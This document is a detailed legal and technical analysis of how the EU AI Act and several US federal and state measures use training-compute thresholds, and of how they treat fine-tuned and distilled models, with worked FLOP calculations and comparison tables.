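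Limited staff may be part of the explanation. To designate a small model, officials must first notice it and then show that it rivals the best, whereas the provider of a model above 10^25 gives them its own figures. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Officials now have outside help from a working scientific panel that could alert the Commission, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

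### Who is responsible after a modification

Many companies adapt a model that someone else trained. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of the modified model. The European Commission considers it the provider if the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission takes this to be the case when the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

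For Qwen3-8B, a third of the original training compute is about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 12 trillion tokens of further training. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modification would have to exceed the systemic-risk threshold by itself to qualify. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than either amount. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may qualify today and says it wrote the rule mainly for the future.

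If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it compares its own compute with a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. The second figure can be much stricter than the normal rule. For a company modifying Qwen3-8B, it would be about a seventeenth of the limit based on the model's actual training compute, so it is worth trying to find out the original total.

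| Original model | Modification that makes the modifier a provider | Resulting duties |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, no systemic risk | More than a third of the original compute | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary, limited to the modification |
| General-purpose, with systemic risk | More than a third of the original compute | The same, plus notification and all systemic-risk duties for the modified model |
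| Either kind, if the modifier cannot know or estimate its compute | More than a third of 10^25 with systemic risk, or of 10^23 without | As above |

The one-third rule leaves a gap for models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2.5 × 10^24 more. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the first company never crossed the threshold, and the second used less than a third of the original compute, so the rule does not make it a provider. Neither would have to notify the Commission unless officials decided that the change was significant enough to set the rule of thumb aside. If the second company had used 3 × 10^24, it would have become the provider of a model with a total of 1.1 × 10^25, because the Commission includes the original training compute.

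None of this applies when the original provider continues to work on its own model. The Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle and counts all of that compute toward one total. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, it may be unclear who is modifying it. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the model's parameters.

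### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the AI Act to make it simpler to apply but did not change the rules described here. The official text as of 27 July 2026 marks every passage that the omnibus changed, and Articles 51 and 52 contain no such marks. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, now gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but that does not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

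The 10^25 figure can change without another vote on the Act. Article 51 requires the European Commission to adjust it by delegated act, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The Commission does not appear to have adopted such an act or revised its guidelines. Its web page for the guidelines still carried the July 2025 version in May 2026.

The biggest change for providers is in enforcement. Besides evaluating models and imposing fines, the Commission can now request specific measures to reduce a model's risks. Mätzler reports that the AI Office's first formal requests for information included additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. These could alert it to a capable model below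 the threshold. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What a small distilled model must do

A company might distil a small model from a larger one and train it from scratch, using more than 10^23 FLOP but less than 10^25. If the European Commission has not designated the model as posing systemic risk, the company has only the basic duties of a general-purpose provider, which the Commission's *General FAQ* sets out. Releasing the model under a free and open-source licence removes some of these duties.

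| Duty | Small distilled model | Same model, open-source | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
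| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

The documentation duty gives regulators some information about models below the threshold. The file must cover the model's design, its training data and the computing resources used to train it, and the AI Office can ask to see it. An official who suspected that a small model was unusually capable could start by requesting the file. An open-source provider does not have to keep such a file, although anyone can download its model and test it.

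To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's parameters and information on its design and use, and must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. A licence that bars commercial use, or requires large companies to obtain separate permission, does not qualify. The Commission treats collecting users' personal data as payment, unless the provider needs the data solely for security.

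A developer that distils into an existing model may have even fewer duties. It could download an open model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tune it on a larger model's answers, which would normally take far less than a third of the compute used to train the open model. Under the one-third rule, the developer would not become a provider of a general-purpose model. The company that trained the open model would still have its duties, but they would not extend to the developer's changes. If the developer built the result into a product, the Act's separate rules for AI systems could still apply.

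The rules are least clear for a company that distils its own systemic-risk model. The European Commission interprets "model" broadly and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It also treats all later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle. On that reading, the small model could count as part of the large one, and the company would have all the same duties for it, even though the annex would let the company exclude the large model's training compute from the small model's total. The guidelines do not resolve this conflict. The AI Office encourages providers to contact it informally during training, and such a company has good reason to do so before release.

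## Testing a model against US federal and state law

In the United States, a small model is usually quick to check. California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26 operations, and their definitions don't let an official designate a model below it, as the European Commission can. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is exempt in all three states, and so are DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Models built from other models are harder to classify, and American lawmakers have changed their approach to them several times since 2023.

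No federal compute threshold is in force. The June 2026 executive order on pre-release access to new models set up a voluntary scheme. Two earlier federal measures used a compute threshold, and the states adopted the same figure and some of the measures' wording.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require companies to report on "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts design biological weapons. A model with 8 billion parameters would have fallen outside this definition however capable it was.

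The order left the technical conditions for reporting to the Commerce Department. Until the department set them, a company had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23. These models are usually much smaller than the leading language models, so the general threshold would have missed them. A company would not have had to report Qwen3-8B, but it would have had to report a biological model trained with the same amount of compute.

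Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster could reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days, so the government would have learned from these reports who could train a model above the threshold.

The order's threshold was based on the computing power used to train a model, but the order did not specify whether that included the training of an earlier model it was built from. Suppose a company took a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it with 10^22 more. The company had to report its version if the original training counted, but not if only the fine-tuning did, because 10^22 operations is a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The order also didn't mention distillation. President Trump revoked it before the Commerce Department had issued a final rule that might have settled these points.

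### The 2025 export rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule mainly restricted exports of advanced chips, but also required a licence to send the parameters of the most powerful closed models to most countries. It identified those models by a threshold of 10^26 training operations. It exempted models whose parameters the developer had published, since anyone could already download them.

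Compute is a weaker basis for an export control than for a duty that starts during training. An export control applies to a finished model, which its developer can test, and is meant to keep a capability from leaving the country. Under this rule, a company could have exported a closed student model trained with 10^24 operations without a licence, even if distillation had given it much of the capability of a teacher model that needed one.

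The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

### SB 1047's two tests

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in August 2024. The bill covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer estimated the cost.

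At Heim and Koessler's prices, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to meet both conditions. That figure would have risen as computing became cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the bill fixed the cost threshold except for inflation adjustments. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, a model trained for $20 million would have stayed exempt, so the agency could not have used this power to bring efficient models under the bill.

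The bill covered fine-tuning more thoroughly. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties for it. A model with less fine-tuning could be a "covered model derivative". Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software were also derivatives. The original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm.

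Read literally, however, the bill excluded nearly all fine-tuned copies from its definition of a derivative. A copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations counted only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would pay for about 1.4 × 10^25 operations at Heim and Koessler's prices. Most fine-tuning costs far less. This reading is hard to reconcile with the bill's other provisions, which required developers to guard against unsafe modifications, so a court might have read the clause more broadly.

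The bill did not mention distillation. A student model trained from scratch on a covered model's answers is not a copy of that model, so it would not have counted as a derivative. A typical student would also have cost too little to be a covered model itself. The bill required developers to plan for someone using their model to create another covered model, but that would not have included a typical student.

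### The veto and the reply to it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed, reproduces much of his veto message. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He wrote that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards to a large system's basic functions, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting.

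Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the governor had criticised it both for not going far enough and for going too far. His reply is partly persuasive, because if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the natural remedy is to cover some of them too, and the veto left both kinds without rules. Legislators also gave a reason in the bill's findings for leaving small models out. They wanted academic researchers and start-ups, as well as large companies, to be able to innovate and have access to computing.

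Newsom was still right that the bill would have missed capable small models. He also objected to strict duties on large models regardless of their use, and the two objections are consistent. But neither his message nor the reply included a way to find the dangerous small models without testing many harmless ones.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and covers no smaller models. SB 1047, which he had vetoed, would have covered any AI model above its thresholds, while SB 53 covers only foundation models, which must be trained on a broad data set. A very large model trained only on protein sequences would probably be exempt from SB 53. The bills' different duties may help explain his change of position. SB 1047 would have barred the release of unreasonably dangerous models and required developers to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 mostly requires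 developers to publish and report information, so a badly set threshold does less harm to companies it covers by mistake.

### What counts towards 10^26 in SB 53

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations count, a developer can't avoid the definition by training with whole-number arithmetic, which the AI Act's count of floating-point operations might leave out.

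The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. A developer that counted only pre-training could therefore wrongly conclude that its model isn't covered. If pre-training took 9 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning added a fifth as many, the total would be 1.08 × 10^26, and the model would be covered.

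The statute has no annex of counting rules like the European Commission's. It doesn't mention synthetic data, abandoned runs or the compute used to train a teacher model. Because the total "shall include" the listed kinds of training, the list may not be complete, and a regulator could argue that other compute counts too. This uncertainty matters mainly to developers near the threshold. A developer at 8 or 9 × 10^25 operations would do well to record what it left out and why.

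### Whose compute counts

Only a "frontier developer" has duties for a frontier model, and the definition of that term matters most when one company builds on another's model. A frontier developer is someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The most natural reading is that the company itself must have used more than 10^26 operations.

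On that reading, a start-up that downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars has no duties. Its version is still a frontier model, because the original training run counts towards the threshold, but the start-up did not supply that computing power. The original developer keeps its duties for the model it released. SB 1047 was meant to make original developers responsible for what others later did with their models, but this statute does not clearly do so.

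The same wording leaves a gap when two companies share a model's training. If another company continued training Llama 3.1 405B on about 29 trillion tokens, using 7 × 10^25 operations, the model's total training compute would be 1.08 × 10^26 operations, but neither Meta nor the other company would have used more than 10^26. If Meta had done the extra training itself, it would be a frontier developer.

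| Who does the training | Model's total | Result in California |
|---|---|---|
| One company pre-trains with 9 × 10^25 and adds 1.8 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | 1.08 × 10^26 | Frontier model; the company has duties |
| Meta trains Llama 3.1 405B and continues with 7 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 | Frontier model; Meta has duties |
| Meta trains Llama 3.1 405B and another company continues with 7 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 | Frontier model, but probably no developer with duties |
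| A start-up fine-tunes an open model trained by someone else with 2 × 10^26 | Just over 2 × 10^26 | Frontier model; the start-up probably has no duties |

The words "intends to use" can bring a developer under the law before it has used the threshold amount of compute. A company that starts a training run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations can tell whether the law applies before it reaches the threshold at the halfway point.

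### The revenue test and the duties

SB 53 places its heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Including affiliates prevents a large company from avoiding the test by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. The revenue test only adds duties for companies that already meet the compute test, so a company with $50 billion in revenue that has never trained a frontier model is exempt, as are all its models. A start-up that meets the compute test but sells little has only the lighter duties, even if it has raised billions from investors and its model is the most capable in the world.

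| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, including its intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
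| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Summarise risk assessments and outside evaluators' involvement in the report on each model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company | No | Yes |

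"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

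These requirements apply only to frontier models, so a covered developer's smaller models are exempt. If a company distils its own frontier model into an 8-billion-parameter student trained from scratch with 2 × 10^24 operations, it doesn't have to publish a report on the student or include it in its framework. The law encourages but does not require the company to report an incident the student causes.

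An earlier version of SB 53 would have covered that student. According to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a company became a "large developer" by training one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Its duties then extended to its other foundation models, whatever their size. The company could leave a model out of its safety plan if the model posed no material catastrophic risk, but it had to explain how it decided this. This would have covered the small models of the companies best placed to distil them, without burdening small developers.

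The legislature dropped this approach in September. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, excluding models below the compute threshold was one of several changes made to answer the bill's opponents. Others raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. The amendments also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the legislature, though the committee's analysis says these may include criteria based on capability.

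Even in the July version, the attorney general could not extend the law to smaller developers, or to those well behind the frontier, without the legislature's approval. If such developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general had to send the legislature a proposal.

### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

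The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". To decide whether a student was covered, someone would have had to establish that:

- the teacher had passed both the compute and the cost threshold, since distilling from another student did not count;
- the student was smaller than the teacher;
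- the training method was supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers;
- the student's capabilities were similar or equivalent to the teacher's;
- the student's final training run had cost more than $5 million.

The condition on capabilities would have been the hardest to apply. The act gave no test for whether two models were "similar", so it was unclear whether a student that matched its teacher in mathematics but was far weaker in history would have qualified. Nor was it clear whether the clause covered students trained by reinforcement learning with the teacher as judge, because that is not ordinarily classed as supervised learning.

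The cost condition would have excluded almost every small model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million pays for about 7 × 10^24 operations. Training a student with 8 billion parameters would take nearly 150 trillion tokens to use that much compute, about four times what Qwen3-8B processed. Even if compute cost twice as much, it would take about 75 trillion. The act counted only the final training run, so a developer could also leave out the cost of generating training data with the teacher.

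Even if a student model met every condition, its maker had duties only if it was a "large developer", a company that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million on one excellent student would have been exempt. The clause would mainly have affected large companies that distilled their own models, and any rival that trained many expensive students.

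Zvi, a supporter of the bill, expected it to catch very few models. For *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a blog post written while the bill awaited the governor's decision, Zvi consulted OpenAI's o3-pro, which answered that probably no existing model met the $5 million cost condition, except possibly Anthropic's Claude Haiku. It predicted that about six more American companies would be making such expensive distillations by 2029. A chatbot's forecast is weak evidence, but the arithmetic on cost also suggests that few models would qualify. A commenter who had seen an earlier draft of the bill without the cost condition explained that, under that draft, an intern who spent a few hundred dollars distilling a very large open model might have brought a hedge fund under the law.

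### Whether the clause survived

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and she signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the law's original article. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its rule on later training is the same as California's, and its definitions no longer include knowledge distillation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, confirms that the amendment removed the distillation clause and the cost threshold.

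| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly trained model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | More than 10^26 operations |
| Distilled model | Covered if its teacher was covered and its own compute cost more than $5 million | No separate rule |
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
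| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No such prohibition |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The amendment narrowed the law for distilled models but broadened it for large models that are cheap to train. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $85 million was exempt under the first version and is covered under the second. As computing gets cheaper, the broader coverage will probably affect more models than the distillation clause would have.

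New York's law still differs from California's in a few ways that matter to a covered company. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. In New York, a large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The New York act's penalty section names only large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 and fails to publish the required report on it.

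The act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, wherever the developer is based. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they are doing academic research.

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois adopted the same definition of a frontier model in July 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) counts the original training run and the developer's later modifications towards the 10^26 threshold. It has no cost threshold, and its definitions contain nothing on distillation, so a distilled model is covered only if its own training total exceeds 10^26.

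Illinois defines a frontier developer slightly differently from California and New York. Those two states refer to the computing power that "the person has used", while Illinois refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". The Illinois wording probably means the same thing, but because the specifications include the original training run, a regulator could argue slightly more easily that a company fine-tuning someone else's frontier model is a frontier developer. A company planning such fine-tuning therefore has more reason to seek legal advice in Illinois than in California.

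Illinois requires audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that neither California nor New York does. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. The auditor is allowed to see unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

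An auditor could catch a covered company that broke its own safety commitments, but is much less likely to catch a company that miscounted its compute and wrongly concluded it was exempt, because that company would not hire an auditor.

Some duties start earlier. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois. Any frontier developer must publish a report on a new model. It must also notify both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general of a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.

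### Federal plans to replace the state laws

The state thresholds may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes an executive order in which President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The firm regards the California and New York laws as prime targets.

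Congress could also displace the state laws. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would override state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reports that the bill's sponsor named the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would replace. The commentary warns that if a court struck down the bill's federal transparency duties, the ban on state rules could remain, leaving developers subject to neither the federal duties nor the state rules. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

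A federal law might treat small models the same way the state laws do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the frontier-model provisions in an earlier draft by the same two representatives closely resembled those of the three states.

### Distilled and fine-tuned models under each measure

In this table, a distilled model is a student trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs. If a developer builds the student by removing some of the teacher's parameters and retraining the rest, the three current state laws probably treat it as a modified version of the teacher. The compute from the teacher's original training run would then count towards the student's total.

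| Measure | Distilled model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | No special rule; reportable only above 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | No rule on whether the original training counted |
| 2025 export rule (withdrawn) | No licence needed for a student at or below 10^26 | Licence needed if the model was closed and its training total exceeded 10^26 |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | No special rule; covered only above 10^26 and $100 million | New covered model if fine-tuned from a covered one with at least 3 × 10^25 and more than $10 million; otherwise possibly a derivative, for which the original developer was responsible |
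| California SB 53 | No special rule; covered only if its own total exceeds 10^26 | Original and later training both count, but a company modifying another's model probably has duties only if it used more than 10^26 itself |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Covered if its teacher was covered, its capabilities were similar and its compute cost more than $5 million | No rule on whether the original training counted |
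| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same count as SB 53; slightly less clear whether a company modifying another's model has duties |

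## Deciding what to count when a model is distilled from another

No law in force adds the compute used to train a teacher model to its student's total. The European Commission's guidelines expressly exclude it, and the Californian, New York and Illinois statutes don't mention distillation. A developer can therefore train a student on the answers of a model far above a threshold and still report a total far below it. Proposals to close this gap work well when one company owns both models but badly otherwise, because only the teacher's developer is sure to know how much compute was used to train it.

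### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary training, a language model has one right answer to aim at for each token. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the training program adjusts the model to make "Canberra" more likely and everything else less likely. When a developer distils on full output probabilities, the teacher processes the same text first. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 80% to "Canberra", 15% to "Sydney" and small amounts to the rest, and the student learns to match the whole set. At each position, the training program tries to reduce this quantity:

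loss = −Σ (teacher's probability for a token) × log(student's probability for the same token)

The sum covers the whole vocabulary and is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student learns that Canberra is the answer and also that Sydney is a far more plausible mistake than "Tuesday". This extra information is one explanation of why distillation works. Another is that a teacher's probabilities are less noisy than raw text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists several explanations and notes that researchers have not agreed on one.

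The other method trains the student on the teacher's answers, like any other text. The answers contain only the words the teacher produced and not the probabilities of the alternatives, so the student learns less from each token. But the developer needs only the access to the teacher that a paying customer has. Epoch AI calls only the first method distillation and treats the second as synthetic data generation. New York's repealed clause would have covered both.

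A student needs little compute mainly because it has few parameters, so each training token takes less computation. It also learns from better material, since the teacher has already extracted the patterns from trillions of tokens of raw text. An early example was DistilBERT, a student of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

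Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, then fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss. A teacher's size and training data affected the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss. A better teacher usually helped, but past a certain point it made the student worse because the student could no longer imitate it well. Distillation beat ordinary training only below a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students.

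Busbridge and colleagues' most relevant result for the law is that, if a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training gives a better student for the same total compute. Distillation is the better choice when the teacher already exists or has other uses. They measured prediction loss in fairly small models, so the result may not hold for the hardest skills of the largest ones. Still, it suggests that a student's compute total can be low because somebody has already spent the compute to train the teacher.

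### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters on 70 trillion tokens. The company then uses the teacher to generate 2 trillion tokens of text and trains a student model with 8 billion parameters on all of it.

| Activity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 8 billion × 2 trillion | 9.6 × 10^22 |
| Generating the student's training text | 2 × 500 billion × 2 trillion | 2 × 10^24 |
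| Training the teacher | 6 × 500 billion × 70 trillion | 2.1 × 10^26 |

The student's own training comes to 9.6 × 10^22, just below the European Commission's 10^23 figure for general-purpose models. Adding the compute used to generate the text makes the total about 22 times larger, at 2.1 × 10^24, which is a fifth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a forty-eighth of the American one. Adding the teacher's training as well brings the total to 2.12 × 10^26, which is above both thresholds.

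If the company instead used the teacher's probabilities on existing text, the total would be about the same, because the teacher would still make one forward pass per token.

The European result assumes that the company keeps nearly everything the teacher writes. The European Commission also counts the compute used to generate discarded text, and in its example only 10 of 100 samples are kept. At that rate, the teacher would have to write 20 trillion tokens for the company to keep 2 trillion. That would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the student above the 10^25 threshold even without counting the compute used to train the teacher. With these figures, the student crosses the threshold once the company keeps less than about a fifth of the text. The EU's rule on synthetic data therefore already covers some students trained on heavily filtered text, though probably few small ones, and the state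 laws have no such rule.

### What the usual count leaves out

Epoch AI and its co-writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter identify the same three sources of compute in distillation, and report that policies typically count only the student's training compute. They consider this a growing problem because leading companies now routinely use distillation to get faster models that are cheaper to run. Meta, for example, used its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, to train the two smaller ones.

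They also report that generating the synthetic data for phi-4, a Microsoft model known for its large share of such data, took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. In the example above, generation takes about 20 times as much compute as training the student, because the teacher is much larger and writes all the text. Counting the compute used to generate data can therefore raise a student's total greatly or only slightly, depending on the two models' sizes.

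Epoch AI's database leaves out ancillary compute such as synthetic data generation. An outsider who applied its method to the example would record the student at 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and no one could tell from that figure that the teacher was trained with 2,000 times as much compute.

Adding up every source of compute would not solve the problem either. Epoch AI points out that an operation spent on one kind of training can add far more capability than one spent on another, and that nobody knows well how the kinds combine. With the teacher's compute included, the 8-billion-parameter student has a slightly higher total than the teacher, although it will usually be less capable. The total is therefore not a useful measure of the student's ability. It shows only that the student had a powerful teacher, which a law could establish without adding up compute.

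Epoch AI and its co-writers do not recommend counting the teacher model's compute. They suggest research into better compute measures, more testing of models, and rules aimed at organisations or at risky uses.

### Legal loopholes in reuse and fine-tuning

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines ways to build a capable model without crossing the thresholds in Biden's order, the AI Act and SB 1047. It groups distillation with two related techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation, under the name "model reuse". In kickstarting, an already trained agent (a model that learns by acting) demonstrates a task to a new one, which may end up outperforming its teacher. In reincarnation, a developer uses what an earlier agent learned to train a new one faster.

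They describe two ways to use a teacher to avoid a threshold. A company can distil a model that is itself below the threshold and get the performance of a larger model that would have been above it. Or it can train a teacher above the threshold, keep it off the market and sell only the student. They add that the second plan depends on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and whether regulators look for models used only inside a company.

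In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the lawyer Zach Harned described the same plan for Europe, with a teacher that the company never markets or uses in the EU. He noted that the plan might fail because the AI Act also allows classification by capability. The Act's preamble is another obstacle because it says, in a passage on internal use, that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" (quoted in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, 2025). An unreleased teacher might therefore be covered if the Act applied to the company's use of it at all. But duties for the teacher would not necessarily extend to the student.

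Pistillo and Villalobos offer two remedies. The first is to cover a reused model whenever its teacher was above the threshold, even if the company never released the teacher. The second is to lower the threshold for reused models in line with the compute they save. They estimate that reuse cuts compute by up to about a factor of ten, which would mean a threshold of 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

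The tenfold figure is a rough one. Some of the evidence for it compares the sizes of models and some compares compute, and the savings vary widely:

- In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a saving of 2.5 times.
- TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than BERT.
- MiniMA took 50 times less compute in a comparison with its teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.
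- A kickstarted agent matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps.
- Reincarnation saved 10 to 15 times the compute when the aim was to match the earlier agent, and 2 to 5 times when the aim was to beat it.

A single discount would treat these cases alike. Under American law, it would also fail to cover the student in the worked example, even if the compute used to generate its data counted, because 2.1 × 10^24 is still well below 10^25. In the EU, the student would be above a threshold of 10^24 because the Commission counts the compute used to generate the text.

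Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their remedies would not burden regulators, since by the end of 2024 fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 operations and fewer than 40 above 10^24. Those counts support a lower threshold, but they are little help in estimating how many developers would be covered if student models inherited their teachers' status, because a student can inherit from a covered teacher at any level of compute. They acknowledge in a footnote that techniques such as distillation are cheap and that many more developers might take them up. A team of six built Orca, one of their examples of a distilled model.

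They also recommend counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The figure comes from a scaling law in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. They estimate that loss varies by about 1% by chance, so an improvement has to reach about 2% to be reliable, which requires 14.4% more compute under the scaling law. They worried that counting all fine-tuning would leave regulators with too much to track, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the time.

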